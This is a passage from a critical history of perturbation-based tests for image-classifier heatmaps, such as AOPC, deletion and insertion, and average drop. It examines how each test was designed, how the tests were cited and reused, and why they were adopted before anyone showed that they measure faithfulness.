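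The experiment also tests a much narrower range of replacements than the definition covers. Arbitrary replacements would include plain sky, grass, another animal's face or a copy of the neighbouring patch, but in practice noise with independent pixels never produces any of these. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the average of 81 random values lies between about 110 and 145 in more than 95% of patches. Ten repeats therefore give ten patches of very similar mid-grey static. A region could count as relevant because static there disrupts the network, even if most natural replacements would not change the network's output.

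The MoRF sequence also departs from the definition, which concerns one region in an otherwise intact picture, because it removes the hundredth region only after removing 99 others. The curve therefore shows the effect of the whole sequence, not the relevance of each region as defined.

The abstract promises "theoretical arguments", but these concern the reasons why LRP won. In the preprint they are scattered through the descriptions of the three methods. The journal version collects them into a list of six properties that a heatmap method should have:

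- It shows the features that support the decision, not just what would change the score.
- Its heatmaps change gradually when the picture changes gradually.
- It explains the particular picture instead of showing what is typical of the class.
- It separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.
- Its values have a consistent scale, so that people can add them up over regions or datasets.
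- Its values have an explicit mathematical relation to the score.

According to Samek and colleagues, LRP has all six properties, and the other two methods have at most some of them. These properties may be reasons to like a heatmap method, but they give no reason to trust AOPC. A method that marked the same pixels in every picture would be perfectly continuous, however badly it explained them. A consistent scale can't help a method in this test, because only the ranking counts.

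Separating positive from negative evidence is the property most likely to affect AOPC directly. The sensitivity and deconvolution heatmaps in this comparison discard the sign when they combine the colour channels, so they may rank a patch that counts strongly against the class near the top. Removing that patch would raise the class score. LRP ranks such patches last.

### What changed in the journal version

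Samek and colleagues submitted the paper to *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in June 2016. The journal put it online that August and printed it in November 2017. The main results were the same as in the preprint, but the journal version included more argument about the design.

| | Preprint, 2015 | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for uniform noise | A region is relevant if arbitrary replacements lower the score | The same, plus a defence of noise as model-free and off-manifold |
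| Reason for 9 by 9 patches | None given | They cover enough of the picture in 100 steps and roughly match the network's filters |
| Patch sizes tested | 9 by 9 | Also 1 by 1, 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 19 by 19 |
| Values of ε for LRP | 0.01 and 100 | Also 1 |
| Arguments for LRP | Spread through the text | Collected as six properties |
| Claim to have raised the question first | Yes | Yes |

The new defence of noise compares it with filling each patch using a model of what photographs look like. Such a model makes its own assumptions, which could bias the result. Uniform noise needs no model, treats all regions equally and, according to Samek and colleagues, samples the whole space of possible images. Needing no model is a real advantage, because two researchers with different models would get different curves, and a model might restore the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. Noise covers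 the whole space only in principle, since practically every sample looks like static.

They then say that uniform noise ensures that they evaluate the classifier on off-manifold pictures, which they now treat as worth testing. In the results section, which they kept, they still attribute the failure of the sensitivity heatmaps on SUN397 to pictures being off-manifold. These two positions are compatible if the aim is to learn how a classifier behaves on any input, but harder to reconcile if the aim is to explain why it gave a label to an ordinary photograph. They don't say in the journal version which aim takes priority.

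The journal version narrows the preprint's main assumption with a small change of wording. The preprint contrasts gradients with regions whose change "in any kind" would probably destroy the prediction. The journal version changes the phrase to "in any way (i.e., randomly)". This is more accurate, because the experiments had tested random changes, but it covers far less than arbitrary change.

The most informative addition is the appendix on patch sizes. LRP with ε came first at every size, so its lead is more convincing than in the preprint. The new value, ε = 1, did better than much larger or smaller ones. Samek and colleagues also report that ε = 100 did much better than 0.01 in the main experiment, so the test could distinguish between two settings of the same method.

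Which method came second depended on patch size. Deconvolution beat sensitivity at 9 by 9 and 19 by 19, but not with smaller patches. Samek and colleagues trace this to the network's filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Deconvolution heatmaps contain many shapes that look like filters, and changing a patch about as large as a filter can destroy the whole response, while changing a single pixel barely affects it. This explanation is sensible, but it weakens the main comparison, because they chose 9 by 9 partly to roughly match the filters, and deconvolution does well at that size. With 3 by 3 patches, the two older methods would have swapped places in the preprint's ranking.

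Changing the patch size also changes how much of the picture disappears. In 100 steps, single pixels cover about 0.2% of it, and patches of 19 by 19 pixels cover about 70%. The appendix doesn't test a random order for any of the new sizes, because the calculations would have taken too long, so it shows which methods did better than others but not whether any of them beat chance.

### The claim to be first

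Samek and colleagues begin their list of contributions by claiming that nobody had yet asked how to evaluate heatmaps objectively, but their own earlier paper contradicts this. In that paper, from July, Bach and colleagues wrote that it wasn't clear how to judge a heatmap beyond looking at it, and offered pixel flipping as a first answer. Samek and colleagues even describe their method as a generalisation of pixel flipping. Their claim makes sense only if the two papers count as a single project.

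Others had faced the problem earlier, in different forms. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) used simulated data because an earlier review had used real ecological data, where nobody knew the true importance of each variable. The best method's rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, while the others scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, scored lowest. Bach and colleagues cite this study, so at least some of them knew that a popular way of explaining networks could fail when tested.

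Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, proposed a method for explaining single decisions of visual recognition networks and tested its correctness empirically. Neither Bach and colleagues nor the journal version of the second paper cites this work. Liu and Wang (2012), in *What Has My Classifier Learned?*, looked for the image regions that support a classifier's decisions. They reported that users could remove inappropriate regions and get a classifier that generalised better. This is a practical check on whether the regions are informative, but it doesn't rank explanation methods. Bach and colleagues cite Liu and Wang as the source of an earlier visualisation method.

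Samek and colleagues could fairly claim to have given the test a general formula and applied it to three existing heatmap methods on about 15,000 photographs, with a random order for comparison. In their conclusion, they go further and write that they have "provided the basis for an accurate quantification of heatmap quality". In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) still described the objective evaluation of such heatmaps as an open problem.

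### Did the test favour LRP?

LRP scored best on a test designed by its own inventors, and Samek and colleagues respond to the suspicion that the test favoured it. They say the test assumes only that good heatmaps rank pixels by their relevance to the classification. LRP is based on a different principle, the conservation of relevance from layer to layer, so they argue that it gains no artificial advantage. They add that the setup was slightly unfavourable to LRP, because LRP was designed for yes-or-no classifiers, where a score of 0 means complete uncertainty, but the networks in the test only had to give the correct class the highest score out of many.

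The point about conservation is correct, since conservation concerns the total of the values and the test uses only their order. But the reply omits something else that LRP and the test have in common. Replacing a pixel of value v and weight w with noise of mean m lowers a linear classifier's score by w(v − m) on average. When m is 0 on the scale the classifier uses, this drop equals the pixel's LRP value, wv. A sensitivity heatmap uses only the size of w, which is why it did badly with the faint pixel in the three-pixel example.

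Deep networks don't follow this formula exactly, so LRP's lead at every patch size is still an empirical result. Samek and colleagues write that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem". Their comparison shows that the gradients were worse than LRP at predicting what happens to the score when static covers part of a photograph, but because of this difference it can't show that the gradients were wrong.

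## How did the test spread and change between 2016 and 2019?

The five researchers who introduced region perturbation soon also used it on an older type of classifier. In 2017 and 2018 other groups published tests that also removed parts of a picture and measured the effect on the classifier. The best known are deletion and insertion. None of the papers that introduced these tests cites the 2015 work for its test, although the tests appear to derive from the 2015 ones.

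### Fisher vectors

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) extended LRP to Fisher vector classifiers three months after the preprint on region perturbation. These classifiers extract tens of thousands of small local features from a photograph, compare them with a statistical model of typical features, average the results and pass them to a linear classifier. Bach and colleagues wanted to use LRP to measure how much such a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, so they first had to show that LRP's heatmaps were meaningful.

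They kept the MoRF order but replaced local features instead of pixels. At each step they swapped 100 features for random ones drawn from the statistical model, up to a total of 10,000 of the roughly 69,000 in an average picture. They worried that blurred pixels might look like sky, water or cloth, and so count as evidence for an aeroplane, a boat or a person, and that random colours might create sharp edges that affected other classes. They expected features drawn from the model to keep the altered input close to the data manifold. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the journal version of the earlier study, submitted six months later, in which the same researchers defended noise because it requires no model and takes the classifier off the manifold.

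The summary score was the average gap between the original prediction and the MoRF curve, which is almost the same as AOPC. They also counted how often the prediction changed sign, from yes to no. Their definition of relevance was slightly weaker than in the preprint. A region now counted as highly relevant if "most modifications" of it, rather than arbitrary ones, caused a sharp decline.

LRP beat a random order, and Bach and colleagues took this as a reason to trust LRP as a measure of context. They also used their test to choose between versions of LRP. By the end of 2015, they had adopted the version with ε = 100 because it did best, even though ε violates the conservation principle on which they had built LRP.

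### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, an attribution method that explains how a network's output differs from its output on a neutral reference input. For handwritten digits the reference was a blank image. They tested it as follows:

1. Take a picture of one digit, such as an 8, and choose a target class, such as 3.
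2. Compute a heatmap for each class and subtract the target's values from the original's.
3. Erase the pixels with the largest differences, up to 157 of them (20% of the picture), but only where the difference is positive.
4. Record the change in the log-odds between the two classes, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

*c-Eval* (2019) lists the four conversions as 8 to 3, 8 to 6, 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, all of which can be made just by removing ink. Pixel flipping could also add ink, which is how threes became eights in 2015. The DeepLIFT test also differs in taking one measurement after all the erasing, so it produces no curve. Shrikumar and colleagues don't explain why they chose 20%.

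On 1,000 pictures per conversion, DeepLIFT did best with its newest rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the blank image to the actual one, did about as well as multiplying the gradient by the input. Guided backpropagation, a relative of deconvolution, did poorly. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest this is because it discards negative values. The test may also have suited the other methods better. If erasing a pixel means setting it to the blank background, the test makes the kind of change that DeepLIFT explains. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input also compare the picture with a blank one, but guided backpropagation does not.

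Later papers built on this test. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP attribution method, repeated the conversion from 8 to 3 on 20 random images and masked 20% of the pixels to match DeepLIFT. *c-Eval* later used the log-odds results as a benchmark for its own metric. The two measures ranked the methods in the same order, except for DeepLIFT's position on images of 4s and 8s.

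### The deletion game

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used removal to produce a heatmap. In what they called the deletion game, a computer searches for the smallest part of a picture whose removal makes the score collapse. A mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (untouched), and the search looks for

m* = argmin λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(Φ(x₀; m)).

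Here Φ(x₀; m) is the masked picture. The first term is the amount removed, weighted by λ, and the second is the score that remains. The opposite "preservation game" is a search for the smallest part that keeps the score high. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used both games to make more detailed heatmaps. The deletion game generally marked fewer pixels, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than preserving it.

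Fong and Vedaldi defined faithfulness more explicitly than the 2015 papers did. They treated an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond to certain inputs, so its faithfulness is the accuracy of those predictions. The rule has to specify the inputs, and their mask does this because it comes with a particular way of removing pixels. With a gradient heatmap, the tester has to supply any prediction about blurred or blacked-out regions.

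Fong and Vedaldi wanted removal to resemble something that could happen to a real photograph. Since they had no model of how photographs arise, they considered three substitutes: a constant colour, noise and blur. The search for a mask often exploited weaknesses in the network instead of finding the object. It produced swirls along the rim of a cup in one case, and in another it put sharp artefacts in the sky when it was supposed to remove a pole. Constant colours and noise caused this more easily than blur because they create sharp contrasts. They therefore used blur for most of their results, made the masks smooth and shifted them slightly at random during the search.

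They also devised a test for comparing heatmaps. They thresholded each heatmap at several levels, drew the tightest box around what remained and blurred the picture inside the box. They then found the smallest box that lowered the class probability by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. Their own method needed the smallest boxes on average.

This result is weaker evidence for their method than it seems, because the search had used blur to lower the same network's probability. They did test simplified versions of their masks on 5,000 pictures with all three kinds of removal, and the probability fell quickly each time. This shows that the masks also work with other replacement values, but not that they work better than the rival heatmaps, which weren't tested this way.

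### Cropping instead of masking

Dabkowski and Gal (2017) worked on a similar idea in parallel in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. They define two regions that an explanation might show. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of a picture that alone allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

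They object that masking always adds evidence as well as removing it. If a tester fills a region with green, the classifier may treat it as grass and raise the probability of "giraffe". They also showed, with a photograph of a tabby cat, that a mask can change the label completely by carrying a pattern too faint for people to notice. Blur makes such patterns harder to produce, but in pictures without fine detail, such as those of a seashore or mountains, it leaves much of the evidence intact.

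For their score, they therefore cut out the tightest rectangle containing the whole salient region, stretched it to the size the classifier accepts and recorded the probability p of the requested class:

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p).

The area a is the rectangle's share of the picture, and a lower score is better. The floor of 0.05 stops tiny crops from dominating. Suppose a dog's face fills 10% of a photograph and gives a probability of 0.7, while the whole dog fills 40% and gives 0.9. The face scores −1.95, which is better than the whole dog's −0.81.

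*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) objects to this preference for the face, but if the face is enough for the classifier, a test of sufficiency should favour it. The paper's proposed replacement measures how much of the heatmap lies inside a box around the object, which brings back the problem of judging explanations by object outlines.

The results on ImageNet with a network called GoogLeNet were:

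| What determines the crop | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.284 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking model | 0.318 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.415 |
| Gradient heatmap | 0.451 |
| Central box covering half the picture | 0.645 |
| The whole picture | 1.366 |

The central box doesn't depend on the heatmap, yet it achieves about two-thirds of the masking model's improvement over the whole picture. Boxes drawn by people who knew nothing about the network score best. Dabkowski and Gal take this as support for their masks, which score nearly as well. It could also mean that the score mostly measures how well a box locates the object, which the crop then enlarges for the classifier. Cropping avoids the evidence that painting over pixels can add, but it changes the object's size and sometimes its proportions.

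### Average drop

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, proposed a refinement of Grad-CAM and three scores to compare the two. They wanted to measure faithfulness, not just how well a heatmap matches a box around the object. Their test multiplies the picture by the heatmap, so that pixels with low values go dark, and runs the classifier on the result. If Y is the confidence on the intact picture and O the confidence on the darkened one, then

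average drop = (100/N) · Σ max(0, Y − O)/Y,

where the sum runs over N pictures. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50%. Dividing by Y removes one problem with AOPC, where pictures with high scores dominate the average. But there is no longer a sequence of removals, so the result depends on the sizes of the heatmap values as well as their order.

The second score is the percentage of pictures on which confidence rises, which could happen if the background was distracting. The third is the percentage on which one method loses less confidence than the other. These are the results for VGG-16, a standard network:

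| | Grad-CAM++, ImageNet | Grad-CAM, ImageNet | Grad-CAM++, VOC 2007 | Grad-CAM, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 36.84 | 46.56 | 19.53 | 28.54 |
| Confidence rises (higher is better) | 17.05 | 13.42 | 18.96 | 21.43 |
| Wins (higher is better) | 70.72 | 29.28 | 61.47 | 39.44 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that both datasets support Grad-CAM++, but Grad-CAM was ahead on one of the three scores on VOC 2007.

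A more serious problem is that a heatmap with the highest value everywhere leaves the picture intact and gets a perfect average drop of zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw part of this problem and asked whether Grad-CAM++ scored better because its heatmaps cover more of the picture. They kept the same share of top-ranked pixels for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ and blacked out the rest. Grad-CAM++ still did at least as well at every share. This check was fairer than average drop, but later papers reused average drop. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) demonstrates the weakness with a sham method called Fake-CAM, which had an average drop of 0.15, compared with 66.42 for Grad-CAM.

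Average drop also varied with the network, from 28–31% for ResNet-50, the most accurate of the three networks tested, to 62–83% for AlexNet, the least accurate. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggested using this link between average drop and accuracy to find networks that generalise better, much as Samek and colleagues had for AOPC.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced an attribution method of the same name and the two tests that made the paper influential. The method needs only the classifier's output. It masks a picture at random thousands of times, runs the classifier on each masked version and gives every pixel roughly the average score of the versions in which it was visible. Each mask starts as a 7-by-7 grid, which is enlarged so that its edges are soft. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per picture for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

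The deletion test starts from the intact picture. It sets a fixed number of pixels to zero at a time, from most to least important, and records the class probability after each step until every pixel is zero. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. It lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels in the same order until the picture is complete. The score is again the area under the curve, but higher is better because restoring the most important pixels first should raise the probability early.

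If insertion used the same replacement value as deletion, it would pass through the same pictures as LeRF removal in reverse. Insertion and deletion can still disagree about a heatmap. Suppose the score is the larger of two pixel values, a and b, both equal to 1, and a third pixel, c, has no effect. Removed pixels become 0.

| Order | Scores in deletion | Area | Scores in insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
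| a, b, c | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| a, c, b | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |

The two rankings score the same on insertion because pixel a is sufficient by itself. The first scores better on deletion because it lists both pixels that must be removed. This is close to Dabkowski and Gal's distinction between sufficient and destroying regions.

Petsiuk and colleagues call the tests "causal metrics", on the intuition that removing the cause of a decision will force the classifier to change it. The tests are causal in that they intervene on the input and observe what happens, unlike comparisons with boxes drawn by people. But each intervention both removes the original pixels and puts something else in their place, and Petsiuk and colleagues don't explain how to separate the two effects. They also don't define what it means for a group of pixels to be the cause of a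 prediction.

### How RISE chose its replacement values

Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion and a constant for deletion for practical reasons. They worried that restoring an oval region on a plain canvas might lead the classifier to detect a balloon. A blurred canvas leaves no sharp edges around the restored region, so false shapes are less of a problem. They also chose blur because it "gives higher scores for all methods".

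Higher scores for every method don't show that blur makes the comparison better. An equal rise would leave the ranking unchanged, and an uneven rise could change it, but that wouldn't show that the new ranking was more accurate. A blurred seashore also remains recognisable, as Dabkowski and Gal had pointed out, so the insertion curve may start high before any pixels have been restored.

Petsiuk and colleagues write that the aim of deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". Blur does this poorly because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail, so they used a constant value. They have a point, because a pixel hasn't really been removed if the classifier can recover its content. But fooling a classifier is different from removing its evidence, and a hard-edged hole can create false shapes just as an oval on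 a plain canvas can. Fong and Vedaldi had also found that constant colours trigger artefacts more easily than blur.

The paper gives no scores for the alternatives, so it does not show how much the results depend on these choices. The published algorithm sets pixels to a constant value of 0, and the colour this represents depends on how the network's input is scaled. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), which ran the tests with the RISE code, describes this colour as mid-grey.

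### The RISE results

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM, a sliding window and LIME on the ImageNet validation pictures. Of these three other methods, only Grad-CAM used the network's internals. The sliding window was a 64-pixel-wide version of Zeiler and Fergus's grey square. LIME hides random combinations of small segments of the picture and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses.

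| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 ± 0.0005 | 0.0980 ± 0.0025 | 0.7267 ± 0.0006 | 0.6663 ± 0.0014 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

The methods ranked in the same order in every column, with RISE first, which makes the ranking more convincing than a single column would. However, RISE's lead in deletion on VGG-16 is only 0.0034. The ± values cover only the variation between three runs of RISE with different random masks.

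The table has no score for deleting pixels in random order, so a deletion score of 0.1076 is hard to interpret. RISE may also have had an advantage similar to LRP's in 2015, because it builds its heatmaps by dimming pixels to zero and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero. This can't explain the whole result, since the sliding window method also hides parts of the picture but came last.

Petsiuk and colleagues say the values are better for ResNet-50, which they find intuitive because it is the better classifier. This is true of the insertion scores, but all four methods have lower, and so better, deletion scores on VGG-16. One possible reason is that a stronger network keeps predicting the right class for longer as pixels are removed, which increases the area under the deletion curve even if the heatmap is just as good.

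They reported a separate result for the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest point of a heatmap falls inside a box people drew around the object. The table shows the percentage of hits for RISE and the best competing method.

| Network and pictures | RISE | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 87.33 | 80.00 (contrastive excitation backpropagation) |
| VGG-16, MSCOCO | 50.71 | 49.60 (contrastive excitation backpropagation) |
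| ResNet-50, VOC 2007 | 88.94 | 90.60 (CAM) |
| ResNet-50, MSCOCO | 55.58 | 58.4 (CAM) |

On ResNet-50, RISE came third on both sets of pictures. It was compared with CAM, two forms of excitation backpropagation and two older methods, none of which appears in the deletion and insertion table. Only RISE has both kinds of result, so the paper can't show whether the two criteria rank methods the same way.

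By the end of 2019, other researchers were running the tests with the published code. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* found that blurring a heatmap improved its insertion score and worsened its deletion score. The paper's method ranked first on deletion without the blur, but tied for third on insertion with it.

### Who cited the 2015 tests

| Test | Year | Replacement value | Order | Summary score | Citation of the 2015 papers |
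|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-vector variant | 2015 | Features drawn from a model | MoRF | Average fall in the score | Both, with credit for the test |
| DeepLIFT digit test | 2017 | Erased pixels | Largest difference between two classes first | Change in log-odds | Pixel flipping paper, for LRP only |
| Smallest suppressing box | 2017 | Blur | No sequence | Size of the box | Pixel flipping paper, for LRP only |
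| Smallest sufficient crop | 2017 | None, as the crop is enlarged | No sequence | Log area minus log probability | Pixel flipping paper, for LRP only |
| Average drop | 2017 | Darkening by the heatmap | No sequence | Average percentage fall | Neither |
| Deletion | 2018 | Constant | MoRF | Area under the curve | Neither |
| Insertion | 2018 | Blurred canvas | Most relevant restored first | Area under the curve | Neither |

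Three of the 2017 papers cite the article that contains pixel flipping, but only as the source of LRP. Their authors may have forgotten its digit experiment or never read it. In reviewing earlier work on editing an image and observing the output, Fong and Vedaldi name Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion and Zhou and colleagues' removal of segments. Dabkowski and Gal also discuss the segment-removal experiment.

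Petsiuk and colleagues write that earlier work motivated the deletion and insertion tests. They most likely mean Fong and Vedaldi's paper, which they cite and whose deletion game has the same name as one of the tests. *REVEX* (2024), a paper on explaining video classifiers, supports this link by describing the area under the curve as a metric for the deletion and preservation games. It also calls average drop a variation on those games, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't cite Fong and Vedaldi.

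## Why was the test adopted before it was justified?

By the end of 2018, researchers could choose among several perturbation tests, but nobody had shown that a better score on any of them meant a more faithful heatmap. The tests' inventors published their reasons for wanting them. Most of these reasons are objections to other ways of judging heatmaps, and some of the objections are strong. The tests probably succeeded for other reasons too, such as the convenience of a single number, but the evidence for these is only circumstantial.

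### The reasons in print

Like Bach and colleagues, Samek and colleagues objected in 2015 to judging heatmaps by the outline of the object, because the blank paper beside a 3 can also be evidence that the digit is a 3. They also discussed photographs of bicycles whose wheels and handlebars are hidden. People expect those parts to matter because they are typical of bicycles, but in these photographs the classifier must have relied on something else, perhaps the cyclist.

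Petsiuk and colleagues made the same objection in 2018 with a photograph of a car that a classifier might recognise by the road. In another of their examples, a standard network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE heatmap for "cow" marked the one black sheep. This is a worse problem for boxes, because there is no cow to draw a box around and so the explanation can't get a localisation score. A deletion test works for any class the network predicts, including a wrong one.

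Both groups also rejected human judgement as the standard. Samek and colleagues said they did not want to imitate how people assess heatmaps, because they were interested in relevance to the classifier. A person would expect a heatmap to mark the gap on the left of a 3, but a network that never saw a 3 in training can't have learned that the gap matters. Petsiuk and colleagues thought that leaving people out made an evaluation "more fair and true to the classifier's own *view*".

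This is a good argument if the aim is to measure faithfulness, but Samek and colleagues didn't follow it consistently. They praised one LRP heatmap for matching human intuition very well, and reported that their scores agreed with their subjective impressions of the heatmaps. Agreement with people can't be evidence for the test if it isn't evidence of faithfulness, though it probably reassured readers.

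The other stated reasons are practical. Samek and colleagues wanted an automated, objective and quantitative measure because other programs might use heatmaps as input. For example, a program could run a resource-intensive analysis only on the regions that a heatmap marks as relevant, without anyone inspecting the heatmap first. Samek and colleagues also pointed out that the test needs no labels. Petsiuk and colleagues added that an automatic score saves time and resources.

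In these papers, "objective" means only that no person's opinion of a heatmap enters the score, and that two laboratories running the same code on the same pictures should get nearly the same number. Someone still has to choose the settings, and even a repeatable score can measure the wrong thing.

### What the alternatives offered

A user study as large as the 2015 comparison would have taken a lot of human time. Samek and colleagues tested seven versions of three heatmap methods on 15,120 pictures. One person judging every heatmap would have had to make 105,840 judgements, which would take nearly 300 hours at ten seconds each. At the speed they reported, computing the test for the seven versions and the random order would have taken one workstation about 18 days, but it could run unattended, and other researchers could repeat the experiment.

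Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collect further complaints about user studies. Online platforms often pay participants badly, other researchers can rarely replicate the results, and participants tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations. This preference puts a method at a disadvantage if the network behaves unexpectedly. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a person who sees a strange heatmap also can't tell whether the heatmap method or the classifier is at fault.

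User studies can also be too easy to pass. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) found that most explanations from a chess-teaching assistant made users more satisfied, whether or not the explanations were good. They criticise the common practice of comparing a new kind of explanation with no explanation. A perturbation test that compares a heatmap with a random one is stricter in this respect, because the random heatmap is a kind of placebo. But no perturbation test can show whether a heatmap helps anyone, and Dembinsky and colleagues still regard human evaluation as the gold standard for that.

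Localisation took much less effort, since people only have to draw the boxes once, and ImageNet already had them. The pointing game takes even less computation, but it ignores everything in a heatmap except the highest point. A method that always put its peak at the centre of the picture would score a hit on every centred object. Two of the three collections that Samek and colleagues used contain scenes, where a label such as "bedroom" describes the whole picture, so there is no single object to put a box around.

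The third option was to compare methods by axioms, which are general properties that an attribution method either has or lacks. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the scores for the picture and for a reference such as a blank image. Sensitivity requires a non-zero value for any pixel that changes the prediction. Sarpong and Commey recommend axioms because a proof about a method holds for every dataset and network, but for the same reason axioms can't rank methods on ImageNet.

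The earlier toy classifier, f = 3a + 2b + c, shows that attributions can satisfy both axioms and still be wrong. With all three pixels at 1 and a blank reference, the correct attributions are 3, 2 and 1. The attributions 1, 2 and 3 also add up to 6 and are all non-zero, so they pass both requirements for this picture, but they rank the pixels in reverse order. A perturbation test easily separates the two heatmaps (3.5 against 2.5). *MambaLIFT* proves completeness for its new method but treats it as an accounting property that doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and tests faithfulness separately with pixel flipping.

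Timing mattered as well. The best-known axiomatic methods for neural networks, integrated gradients and SHAP, appeared in 2017, two years after pixel flipping.

Researchers could also build artificial data with a known answer, as Olden and colleagues had done in ecology. Nauta and colleagues describe a later example that uses computer-generated flowers. Only colour distinguishes the classes, so a good heatmap should mark the coloured area. This test works only if the network has learned the intended rule, and a method that succeeds on artificial flowers might not succeed on photographs.

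| Evaluation | Main cost | What it measures | Could it rank methods on ImageNet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User study | Recruiting and paying people | How convincing or useful people find a heatmap | On a small sample |
| Localisation and pointing game | Drawing boxes, once per picture | Overlap with a labelled object | Yes |
| Axioms | A proof for each method | Whether the calculation has a general property | No |
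| Artificial data | Building the data and training a network on it | Agreement with a known answer | No |
| Perturbation test | Computer time | Change in the score when pixels are replaced | Yes |

Of these options, only the perturbation test could rank methods on ImageNet by how the classifier responded. That made it an attractive and probably reasonable choice in 2015. But this is only a reason to prefer the test to the others, which is weaker than a reason to believe its results.

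### Reasons inferred afterwards

The inventors of the tests don't give any of the following reasons, so the case for each depends on indirect evidence.

Computer vision researchers were used to comparing programs by their benchmark scores on a shared set of pictures. Simonyan and colleagues entered heatmaps in an ImageNet contest in 2013, before anyone had published a perturbation test for them. Zeiler and Fergus cited their network's ImageNet error to defend the changes they had made to it. A perturbation test let authors compare explanation methods by score too. This habit probably helped the test spread, but it can't explain why authors would choose perturbation over localisation, which also produces a score on shared pictures.

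In machine learning, an ablation study removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the system performs. Removing pixels looks like the same experiment applied to the input, which may have made the test seem familiar, but there is little evidence that this contributed to its early adoption. One later heatmap method is called Ablation-CAM, and *MambaLIFT* reports ablations of its own components alongside its pixel-flipping results, but both came long after 2015. The analogy is also imperfect, because researchers who remove part of a network often retrain what remains, while a perturbation test uses the original classifier throughout.

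**Intuition.** There is better evidence for this explanation, because authors have kept using the intuition where a justification might be expected. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for object detectors, argues that removing truly critical regions should cause a steep drop in performance, and that a sharp decline therefore indicates a good heatmap. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if removing important pixels always lowers the score, the score could also fall for some other reason. The argument is easy to accept because the two claims sound equivalent.

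**Software and public networks.** Samek and colleagues used networks that others had trained and published, and Petsiuk and colleagues downloaded theirs from a public collection. Anyone with a new heatmap method could likewise test it without training a network. By 2019 researchers were also reusing the RISE code. Larger toolkits followed, including Quantus and Xplique, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) mentions Xplique in its account of deletion and insertion. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, a 2023 survey found 86 evaluation metrics in 17 toolkits. Most of this software arrived too late to explain the early adoption, but it makes the tests easy to keep using.

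Papers that introduced a new attribution method often introduced a test as well, and the new method usually scored best on it.

| New method | Test introduced with it | Result for the new method |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | Pixel flipping | No rival method tested |
| DeepLIFT | Turning one digit into another | Best with its newest rule |
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | Smallest suppressing box | Best |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking model | Smallest sufficient crop | Best of the heatmap methods |
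| Grad-CAM++ | Average drop and two related scores | Ahead on five of six scores |
| RISE | Deletion and insertion | Best |

Region perturbation fits the pattern too, since the inventors of LRP used it to compare LRP with older methods. This pattern can arise without bad faith. People who think of relevance in a certain way tend to build both a method and a test on that idea, and a method that lost on its inventors' own test might never have been published.

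Once a method has won on a test, anyone claiming to improve on it has to report the same test. Average drop seems to have spread this way from Grad-CAM++. The 2025 review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* lists it with insertion and deletion among the usual measures for that family of methods.

### Nothing to prove it against

Proving that a test measures relevance requires a definition of relevance, and in 2015 there was no agreed one. Bach and colleagues admitted that LRP's conservation rule allowed many different heatmaps, including misleading ones. The closest they came to a definition was "the local contribution to the prediction function", an intuition from linear classifiers that doesn't carry over to deep networks, where pixels interact.

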